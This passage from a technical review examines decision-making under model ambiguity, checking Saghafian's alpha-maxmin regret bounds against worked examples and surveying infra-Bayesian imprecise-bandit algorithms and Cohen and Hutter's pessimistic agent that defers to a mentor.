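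This reading is also a problem for the fourth lemma, which covers arbitrary policies. Suppose a policy opens the favoured door when its belief in that door is at least 0.85 and opens the other door when the belief is slightly lower. After one signal, a sensor with accuracy 0.85 and one with accuracy 0.8499 lead to opposite actions, so the difference in value does not shrink with ε. The lemma is sure to hold only if the actions after each sequence of observations stay fixed, as they do in the third lemma. But $\pi_\alpha$ chooses actions based on beliefs, so its actions after the same observations can change from one model's filter to another's.

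The theorem survives, because the optimal value function for a known model has no such jumps. It is the maximum of linear functions whose coefficients are at most $g/(1-\beta)$, so updating with another model from the set changes its reward-to-go by at most $nk\varepsilon g/(1-\beta)$. Over an infinite horizon these changes add up as follows:

- The recursion's value differs from the optimal value for the true model by at most $\beta nk\varepsilon g/(1-\beta)^2$.
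- The reward that $\pi_\alpha$ earns under the true model, with the true filter, differs from the recursion's value by at most $\beta(1+\beta)nk\varepsilon g/(1-\beta)^3$.

The loss is at most the sum of the two, $2\beta nk\varepsilon g/(1-\beta)^3$. In the case with β = 0.9, this is $7{,}200\,\varepsilon g$, less than a third of Saghafian's figure, so his bound is not tight in the usual sense.

An agent that does not know the true filter can pick one model from the set and always update with it. By the coupling argument, this adds at most $720\,\varepsilon g$ to the loss. The total of $7{,}920\,\varepsilon g$ is still below the $22{,}680\,\varepsilon g$ in Saghafian's theorem, so the theorem's bound also holds for this agent, even if its filter is wrong. The theorem does not cover cases where the true model is outside the set.

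### The price of ambiguity for a worker

Saghafian applies the theorem to his job-matching problem, where the ambiguity is about how well new tasks would suit the worker. In each period, a task with match level $\theta$ succeeds with probability $\theta$ and pays 1 if it succeeds. The worker's price of ambiguity is the most he can lose compared with a worker who knows the true distribution of match levels across new tasks.

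For each match level, take the probability that a new task has that level, and multiply it by the average probability that a new task succeeds, and separately by the average probability that it fails. The largest difference between models in any of these products is the tightness, $\varepsilon^*$. With $n$ match levels, of which the highest is $\theta_n$, the price of ambiguity over $T$ periods is at most

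$$\frac{3\,\xi^*\beta(3-\beta)(1-\beta^T)\,\theta_n}{(1-\beta)^3},\qquad \xi^*=\min\Big\{2n\varepsilon^*,\ \frac{3(1-\beta)}{3-\beta}\Big\}$$

Saghafian concludes that the loss is relatively small, especially for a worker with a low $\varepsilon^*$, $\theta_n$ or β. A small example suggests that the loss is indeed small, but that the formula does not show this. Suppose a task succeeds with probability 0.8 if it suits the worker and 0.2 if it does not, and either 50 or 60 per cent of new tasks suit the worker. Switching yields no reward for one period, β is 0.9, and the horizon is infinite.

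Here $\varepsilon^*$ is 0.086, which is large enough for the cap to apply, and the formula limits the price of ambiguity to 648. But the worker can expect to earn at most 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8 in total, even if every task suits him. The bound would fall to 8 only if he knew the share of suitable tasks to within about 0.06 of a percentage point.

The actual loss is at most about 1 per cent of the worker's expected earnings. With either share, the best policy is to switch as soon as failures outnumber successes, which is worth 6.32 if the share is 50 per cent and 6.73 if it is 60 per cent. An α-maxmin worker does not know which share to use as his initial belief about a new task. If he uses 50 per cent, he follows the best policy at every α. If he uses 60 per cent and is very pessimistic about what he would find by switching, he waits until failures lead by two, which lowers his expected earnings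 by about 0.06 if the true share is 50 per cent and 0.02 if it is 60 per cent.

### An experiment with 231 starting beliefs

Saghafian also measures the loss directly, using the unemployment problem with three models and three steps. He places an agent at each of 231 starting beliefs, spaced 0.05 apart over the triangle of possible beliefs. For each α, he computes every agent's policy and its loss under each model, with no approximation. He then averages each agent's loss over the models, treating them as equally likely, and adds up the averages.

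The loss is lowest at about α = 0.7, and values between 0.6 and 0.9 do nearly as well. Maxmin does worse than these values, and maximax, which considers only the best case, does worse still. Saghafian reports the same pattern in other settings but gives no figures.

All the losses are small. A plot in Saghafian's 2015 draft shows total losses between 1.0 and 2.2 for the 231 agents, so the average agent loses less than 0.01 at any pessimism level α. The policies are worth a little over 5, so the best and worst α differ by at most about 0.1 per cent of that value. This set of models is only 0.36-tight, and the theorem's bound on the loss is about 395. But no policy could lose more than about 1.2 in this problem, because every immediate reward lies between 1.4 and 1.8 and the terminal reward hardly varies.

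The ranking of pessimism levels also depends on weighting the models equally. No policy can achieve a better average over equally weighted models than the one a Bayesian with an even prior would choose. Li and Denton compute this kind of policy for a given set of weights, but Saghafian's experiment does not include one. An agent that could tune α to minimise the equally weighted average would already have the prior that α-maxmin was supposed to make unnecessary.

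The two-door example shows how the weights determine the best α. The table gives the average regret of the three policies considered earlier, and the range of α at which an agent that ranks them by α-maxmin would choose the one with the lowest average:

| Probability of the better sensor | Wait for a lead of three | Three in a row | Walk away | Best α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.22 | 2.30 | 4.64 | below 0.21 |
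| 0.7 | 3.65 | 2.70 | 3.61 | 0.21 to 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 6.08 | 3.10 | 2.58 | above 0.43 |

With equal weights, as in Saghafian's experiment, walking away is best. This is already the maxmin choice, so an intermediate α has no advantage. In this example the best α mostly reflects how likely the analyst thinks the worse sensor is. The advantage of intermediate values in the unemployment problem therefore depends on its three models and their equal weights, and either extreme could be best in another problem.

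### Small changes in α

An agent's designer can rarely justify α = 0.7 over α = 0.72, so it matters whether the difference changes the policy. Saghafian claims that around any α strictly between 0 and 1 there is a range within which the policy doesn't change, because each action stays optimal in the same region of beliefs. He compares an action's regions under two values of α by their Hausdorff distance, which is the furthest that any point of either region lies from the other, and states that this distance is exactly zero within the range.

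As stated, the claim is too strong. Suppose the two-door agent can listen once more, and its belief in the left door is $b$. In the relevant range, one signal from the weaker sensor is not enough to justify opening a door, so the worst-case reward-to-go is 0. With the better sensor it is $23.5b-15$. Listening is therefore worth $-1+(1-\alpha)(23.5b-15)$, and the agent prefers it to walking away when

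$$b>\frac{1}{23.5}\Big(15+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\Big)$$

This threshold is 0.723 at α = 0.50, 0.725 at α = 0.51 and 0.745 at α = 0.60. Any change in α, however small, moves the threshold and therefore the region in which the agent listens.

If one action is strictly better than the others at some belief, it remains the best there after a small enough change in α. Over a finite horizon, an agent with a given starting belief and finitely many models can reach only finitely many beliefs, so a small enough change in α doesn't change what the agent does unless two actions tie for best at one of those beliefs. How small the change must be depends on the problem. An agent with a belief of 0.73 in the left door listens at α = 0.50 but walks away at α = 0.54.

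## Learning with incomplete hypotheses

The regret bounds so far compare the agent with one that knows the true model. That standard is too demanding for an agent whose hypotheses leave part of the world undescribed. For example, a hypothesis may specify only that every signal from a sensor has an accuracy of at least 0.80. The agent can act on this hypothesis and test it, but the hypothesis does not determine which policy would earn the most. Vanessa Kosoy and her co-authors therefore measure regret against the reward that an agent could guarantee if it knew the true hypothesis and nothing more.

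### Regret against the worst-case value

In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, and receives a random reward from the one it chooses. Aryal and colleagues give an example with two arms. Arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 does so with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities can change in every round by any rule. An agent that always chooses arm 2 receives at least 0.4 per round on average, and no policy can guarantee more, because the probabilities may be 0.3 and 0.4 in every round.

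The table compares two benchmarks for this agent over 1,000 rounds, in worlds where the probabilities happen to stay fixed:

| Probabilities for arms 1 and 2 | Expected reward from arm 2 | Regret against the worst-case value | Regret against the best arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.4 | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 and 0.4 | 400 | 0 | 300 |
| 0.7 and 0.8 | 800 | −400 | 0 |

In the second world the agent gives up 0.3 a round forever, and the new benchmark does not count this as a loss.

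One reason to accept such a weak benchmark is that stronger ones can be unachievable. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, cite a family of problems with changing states where regret against the best choice in hindsight must grow exponentially with episode length. The weak benchmark also becomes more demanding as the agent considers sharper hypotheses. Suppose the agent in the second world also considers the hypothesis that arm 1 always pays with probability at least 0.6. Both hypotheses are true, so an agent with low regret on every true hypothesis must average about 0.6 in the long run, and it has to learn to pull arm 1 to do so.

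Kosoy and Pathak note in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) that older methods already achieve this when there are finitely many arms. The standard algorithm Exp3 keeps regret against the best fixed arm in hindsight to about $\sqrt{KN}$, up to logarithmic factors, for $K$ arms and $N$ rounds. The best arm for the true hypothesis earns at least its worst-case value in every round, so the same bound holds for regret measured against that value. New methods are needed when there are too many arms to try them all.

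### Imprecise bandits

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) illustrates this case with a simplified city. Residents drive to either a beach or a cinema, and another road crosses both routes at traffic lights. Each day the agent sets how long each light stays red or green and then observes the traffic. The expected number of leisure trips and the expected traffic on the crossing road are fixed but unknown. But the split between beach and cinema can change arbitrarily from day to day, even in response to the lights.

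A hypothesis here consists of two averages, and it allows every distribution of traffic that has them. The agent wants to minimise the time drivers spend waiting. If both intersections use the same timings, the total waiting time does not depend on the split. Because the problem is symmetric and waiting time is a convex function of the timings, such a plan is the best one for the worst case. The agent therefore only has to learn the two averages. Ordinary bandit methods do not fit this problem because some assume that each arm has a fixed expected reward and others that the reward varies smoothly with the arm, while drivers may change their behaviour abruptly.

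In general, a hypothesis $h$ assigns each arm $x$ a credal set $h(x)$ of distributions over outcomes. In each round the agent picks an arm, nature picks any distribution in that arm's set, and the agent sees the outcome. The worst-case value of an arm is $v_h(x)=\min_{P\in h(x)}\mathbb E_P[r]$, where $r$ is the reward. If $h$ is true, the regret over $N$ rounds is

$$N\max_x v_h(x)\;-\;\min_{\text{nature}}\ \mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^N r_t\Big]$$

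where the minimum covers every way nature can behave without violating $h$.

Kosoy proves bounds for hypotheses with a linear structure. Each hypothesis has a parameter vector $\theta$ and restricts only the average outcome $y$, which must satisfy equations that are linear in $\theta$ and in $y$. The reward must be convex in the outcome and cannot change too fast. The algorithm, called IUCB, has one setting, $\eta$, which allows for chance variation:

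1. It starts with every hypothesis as a candidate.
2. It finds the candidate with the highest worst-case value and selects the best arm for that candidate.
3. It plays this arm repeatedly and averages the outcomes. After $\tau$ rounds, it measures how far each candidate lies from the parameter vectors that fit the average exactly. It stops once the farthest candidate is at a distance of at least $2(D_Z+1)\eta/\sqrt\tau$, where $D_Z$ is the number of dimensions of $\theta$.
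4. It discards every candidate at a distance of more than $\eta/\sqrt\tau$ and returns to step 2.

The algorithm is optimistic about which hypothesis holds but pessimistic about what nature will do within it. With high probability the true hypothesis remains a candidate, so the selected candidate's worst-case value is at least as high as the true hypothesis's. If the outcomes fit the selected candidate, the agent earns at least that value and has no regret; otherwise, it eventually discards the candidate. Because of the long wait in step 3, each cycle shrinks the set of candidates considerably, so few cycles are needed. The agent may never identify the true hypothesis, but this does no harm if nature's behaviour keeps fitting a more favourable one.

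With a suitable $\eta$, the regret is at most of the order of

$$R\,S^{-1}D_Z^2\,D_W^{5/6}\sqrt N+D_Z^2\,C$$

up to logarithmic factors. $D_W$ is the number of independent equations and $C$ is the range of the rewards. $R$ measures the size of the largest hypothesis. It can be large if, for some arms, the equations depend strongly on some directions of $\theta$ and hardly at all on others.

$S$ measures how steeply the flat surface defined by the equations crosses the boundary of the set of possible outcomes. Each point on the surface but outside the set has a ratio: its distance from the set divided by its distance from the nearest point that lies in both. $S$ is the lowest such ratio. If the surface meets the boundary at a shallow angle, $S$ is close to 0, and an average outcome that almost satisfies the equations can be far from any that nature may produce. In many problems where a hypothesis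 fixes some conditional probabilities and leaves others free, $S$ is 1.

The bound does not depend on the number of arms, because the algorithm plays only arms that are best for some hypothesis. Kosoy also proves lower bounds showing that any bound of this kind must depend on $D_Z$, $S$ and $R$, though perhaps less strongly. Whether it must also depend on $D_W$ is open. In the special case of ordinary linear bandits, the bound grows with $D_Z^2$, while the best known algorithms have bounds that grow with $D_Z$.

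Regret grows only with the logarithm of $N$ if the hypotheses are well separated. This means that whenever the arm selected under one hypothesis would be a mistake under the true hypothesis, the sets of average outcomes that the two hypotheses allow for that arm are at least a fixed distance $g$ apart. The regret bound is proportional to $1/g$.

The restriction to equations is important. In one of Kosoy's examples, the hypotheses turn into inequalities as $S$ approaches 0, and regret must then grow at least as fast as $N^{(D-3)/(D-1)}$, where $D$ is the dimension of the space containing the arms. With $D=21$, this is $N^{0.9}$. The ranges in the two-armed example are also inequalities, but Exp3 works there because there are only two arms.

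### A general measure of difficulty

Appel and Kosoy drop the linear structure and ask which classes of hypotheses an agent can learn at all. To answer this, they adapt the decision-estimation coefficient, a measure originally developed for hypotheses that fix one distribution per action. Suppose the agent's current estimate of the world is $\bar M$ and it picks its action at random from a distribution $p$. Some hypotheses will be hard to distinguish from $\bar M$ using the resulting data. If one of them has a high value and $p$ yields little reward under $\bar M$, the agent may be missing out on a lot of reward without finding out. The coefficient measures how large this loss can be when the agent chooses $p$ as well as possible.

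With incomplete hypotheses, the distance between estimate and hypothesis has to be asymmetric. If $\Psi$ and $\Phi$ are sets of distributions, let

$$D(\Psi\to\Phi)=\max_{\mu\in\Psi}\min_{\nu\in\Phi}D(\mu,\nu)$$

where $D(\mu,\nu)$ is the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how easily data can tell two distributions apart. Suppose the estimate is that arm 1 pays with probability 0.7, and the hypothesis allows anything from 0.3 to 0.7. The distance from estimate to hypothesis is 0, because a world that fits the estimate also fits the hypothesis. In the other direction, the squared distance is about 0.083.

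Let $V_M$ be the highest worst-case value under hypothesis $M$, and $f^{\bar M}(a)$ the worst-case expected reward of action $a$ under the estimate. The new coefficient is

$$\min_p\max_\mu\Big\{\mathbb E\big[V_M-f^{\bar M}(a)\big]\;:\;\mathbb E\big[D^2(\bar M(a)\to M(a))\big]\le\varepsilon^2\Big\}$$

where $a$ comes from $p$, and $\mu$ spreads a total weight of at most 1 over the hypotheses. A hypothesis whose squared distance is twice the limit can therefore still count with half its weight. Appel and Kosoy call this version fuzzy, and they introduced it because a sharp cutoff gave no guarantee for hypotheses just beyond the limit.

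The algorithm alternates between estimating the world and drawing an action from the best $p$ for that estimate. Its regret bound depends on the coefficient and on the quality of the estimates. The estimator must be accurate in the asymmetric sense and must also avoid overstating rewards for long. In the example above, an estimate of 0.7 counts as perfectly accurate even if nature always uses 0.3, but it overstates the reward by 0.4 a round. Appel and Kosoy's estimator avoids prolonged overstatement by imitating a prediction market.

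They also prove a lower bound. It doesn't match the upper bound, but the two together determine which hypothesis classes allow regret to grow like $N$ raised to a power less than 1. For the linear bandits above, the new theory reduces the dependence on the dimension from $D_Z^2$ to $D_Z$.

The theory extends to problems with states by treating a whole episode as a single round. An action is then a plan for the episode, and the outcome is everything the agent observes during it. Appel and Kosoy apply this to problems where the agent sees the state and nature picks each transition from a set of distributions. For episodes of $H$ steps with $n$ states and $k$ actions, their bound on the regret over $N$ episodes is of the order of $H\sqrt{n^3kN}$, up to logarithms. The previous bound was $H^2(nkN^2)^{1/3}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is lower once $N$ exceeds $n^7k/H^6$,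 which is 400 million episodes for 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps.

Their algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and it is an open question whether an efficient one can match the $\sqrt N$ rate. An efficient algorithm with this rate exists if the agent can see nature's choices, but Appel and Kosoy consider that assumption unnatural here, since "nature" stands for whatever the agent cannot model.

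### Which robust bandits a computer can solve

Kosoy and Pathak find a case of imprecise bandits (also called robust bandits) that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time with regret of order $\sqrt N$, up to logarithmic factors. The arms and the outcomes must each form a Euclidean ball, the reward must be linear, and each hypothesis must require the arm $x$ and the average outcome $y$ to satisfy linear equations. As before, the surface defined by these equations must not merely touch the edge of the set of outcomes.

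Their agent keeps a record of what nature has done instead of a list of candidate hypotheses. It combines each arm and average outcome into a vector $w=(1,x,y)$ and stores these vectors in a matrix $V$. The quantity $p(x,y)=w^\top V^{-1}w$ is small if outcome $y$ after arm $x$ resembles what the agent has seen, and large if it would be a surprise. The agent gives each arm the score

$$\min_y\big[r(x,y)+\lambda\,p(x,y)\big]$$

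and plays the arm with the highest score. This is a worst case in which surprising outcomes count for less.

The agent keeps playing the same arm until $n\,p(x,\bar y)$ reaches 1, where $\bar y$ is the average of the $n$ outcomes since it began. It then updates $V$ and computes new scores. Each update at least doubles the determinant of $V$, so there are about $\log N$ updates. The regret between two updates is at most about $\lambda+n/\lambda$, so the total over all updates is at most about $\lambda\log N+N/\lambda$. Setting $\lambda=\sqrt N$ makes both terms about $\sqrt N$. The agent doesn't need to learn about directions in which nature doesn't move, since these cannot increase its regret.

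Kosoy and Pathak first proved a rate of $N^{2/3}$ with a simpler version that plays each arm for a fixed number of rounds. After a million rounds, the two rates differ by a factor of ten, ignoring constants and logarithms. (They report that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, found the improvement from their accumulated notes.)

Any of three small changes makes the problem NP-hard, which means no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. The changes are replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex (the set of all probability distributions over finitely many results), letting the arms form a general polytope, and letting the equations contain products of the arm, the hypothesis and the outcome. In each case, finding the best arm is hard even for an agent that knows the true hypothesis. In another example, this planning step is easy, but learning is still hard.

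### An infra-Bayesian agent in practice

Aryal and colleagues implemented an infra-Bayesian agent for bandits and similar problems. It represents its beliefs as a finite list of a-measures (weighted distributions with offsets) and keeps only those that can determine a worst case. The only history it needs to store is the number of pulls and rewards for each arm. It can average some hypotheses by probability and keep others separate, so that those affect its choices only through the worst case. With a single a-measure, its results exactly matched those of an ordinary Bayesian agent in four test bandits.

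The test with Knightian uncertainty uses the two-armed bandit from the start of this section. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2. The baselines are Bayesian agents that each put all their prior weight on one corner of the allowed region, and some of them pull arm 1. Aryal and colleagues measure regret against the best arm for the actual probabilities. The infra-Bayesian agent's regret is at most 0.3 a round, which occurs when the probabilities are 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2. The regret of a Bayesian agent that pulls arm 1 can reach 0.5 a round, when the probabilities are 0.3 for arm 1 and 0.8 for arm 2.

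This is weak evidence of an advantage. As Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed region would also pull arm 2. The test also judges agents by their worst-case regret, and the infra-Bayesian agent is designed to protect against bad worst cases. Another agent does better on this measure, because the infra-Bayesian agent maximises its worst-case reward rather than minimising its worst-case regret. An agent that pulls arm 2 with probability 5/8 and arm 1 otherwise never loses more than 0.19 a round on average, provided nature cannot see its random choice. The test also doesn't involve learning, since the infra-Bayesian agent would pull arm 2 whatever it saw.

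A second experiment does involve learning. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. In a safe world there is nothing else to know. In a risky world, the arm that pays more often also has a small chance of a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent gives the two arrangements of the arms equal probability, but assigns no probability to the world being risky. The table compares it with Bayesian agents that always take the action that looks best:

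| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does much better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with a correct prior. It loses reward when most worlds are safe, because it prepares for a risky world by looking for the arm that gives rewards less often. The median regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 pulls of that arm, at a loss of 0.4 each. The figures fit runs of 100 rounds with a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe per pull of the dangerous arm. At those values, a Bayesian who knew which arm gave rewards more often would avoid it if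 the probability of a risky world exceeded even 4 per cent. The wrong prior therefore causes the failure only if it gives a very high probability to the world being safe.

The third test is a version of Newcomb's problem, with 1 dollar in the transparent box and either 10 dollars or nothing in the opaque one. The predictor is right with probability $\alpha$. If the agent takes only the opaque box with probability $p$, the predictor expects this with probability $p(2\alpha-1)+1-\alpha$, and the agent's expected reward is ten times that probability, plus $1-p$. Taking one box is therefore best if $\alpha$ is above 0.55, and taking both is best if it is below. The agent chose correctly on both sides of this threshold. But it was given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance and had nothing to learn, so the test confirms only that it maximises this formula over policies.

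All these problems are stateless, with few outcomes and few hypotheses, so they do not test the agent on anything like a POMDP.

### Pessimism over complete models, with a mentor

The agent in Cohen and Hutter's (2020) *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* also plans for a worst case, but each of its hypotheses is a complete model that gives the probability of every observation and reward after every history. The agent puts a prior on a countable set of these models and updates it by Bayes' rule. At each step it adds models to a set, from most to least probable under the posterior, until their combined probability exceeds a fixed threshold $\beta$. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case value over that set.

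Suppose an agent plays a repeated two-door game and, after each listening round, learns where the prize was. It gives the better sensor a probability of 0.9 and the weaker one 0.1. If $\beta$ is 0.85, the agent needs to consider only the better sensor, and it waits for a lead of three. If $\beta$ is 0.95, it must consider both sensors, so it walks away. On its own, it would then never get the signals that could change its mind.

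A mentor, such as a human expert, prevents this by choosing the action whenever the agent defers. At each step, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its posterior beliefs and computes how well that mentor would do in that world. It defers if the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is zero, the lowest possible. In the two-door game, a mentor who listens would provide the missing signals. If the sensor is the better one, about seven signals on average raise the agent's probability of that from 0.9 to 0.95, after which the agent listens by itself.

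Cohen and Hutter prove that the value of the agent's policy at least approaches that of the mentor's policy, while the probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero. They also prove that, for an event within a chosen level of complexity, one can choose the models and $\beta$ so that, with probability as close to 1 as desired, the agent never causes the event unless it has happened before, though the mentor might. The designers don't have to specify the event. A sufficiently pessimistic agent also considers models that agree with all the data so far but give no reward after such an event, and it can't refute them without causing the event.

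IUCB does the opposite, acting on the most favourable of the competing hypotheses until the data refute it. This works well if each round starts afresh and mistakes do little harm, but it is dangerous if a single mistake can do permanent harm.

Using complete models requires assuming realizability. Cohen and Hutter assume that the true world and the mentor's true policy are both in the sets the agent considers. They describe the assumption about the world as innocuous for a set that includes every computable model, but no computer can update a posterior over such a set exactly. With a smaller set, pessimism can fail. Take the earlier agent that considers only accuracies of 0.85 and 0.95 when the truth is 0.65. The 0.85 model soon holds more than the share $\beta$ of the posterior by itself, so the agent takes the worst case over that wrong model alone and keeps listening at a loss. A mentor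 who always walks away does not help, because the agent's model assigns a higher value to listening. An incomplete hypothesis, such as an accuracy of at least 0.6 on every signal, would be true here and would lead the agent to walk away.

### Hidden states

Cohen and Hutter's guarantee applies more directly to partially observable problems than the others do. Their models only have to give the distribution of the next observation and reward after any history, which a POMDP with known probabilities does. Their results therefore hold for any POMDP in the agent's set of models. But the performance results are only asymptotic and don't bound how much the agent loses in the meantime.

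Appel and Kosoy's framework also allows hidden states within an episode, since an action can be any plan based on what the agent observes. But the two-door game with at most five signals per round has about $2\times10^{17}$ plans, because the agent can respond differently to every sequence of signals. If the agent treated the plans as unrelated arms, Exp3's bound would be useless until there had been at least as many rounds as there are plans. A useful bound would have to exploit what the plans have in common. The bound for visible states does this, but it applies only when the agent sees the state.

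Efficient computation is also difficult. In a POMDP with finitely many observations, the possible distributions over observations form a simplex, and using a simplex as the set of outcomes is one of the changes that made Kosoy and Pathak's problem NP-hard.

If the hidden state persists from one round to the next, an incomplete hypothesis can treat it as part of nature. Kosoy's traffic example allows for this, since earlier settings of the lights may have changed drivers' habits. The earlier example of the monopolist that overlooked the effect of one sale on the next shows the drawback. Even if the monopolist cannot track this effect, it can hold the true hypothesis that the probability of a sale is between 0.4 and 0.9 at the low price of 2 and between 0.2 and 0.8 at the high price of 3. The worst-case revenues are 0.80 and 0.60, so it charges the low price and earns 1.60 a period. This is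 more than the 1.50 it earned with the wrong model, but less than the 1.87 it could earn by taking the last sale into account. The hypothesis guarantees only 0.80 a period, because it allows for a world in which every period follows a missed sale.
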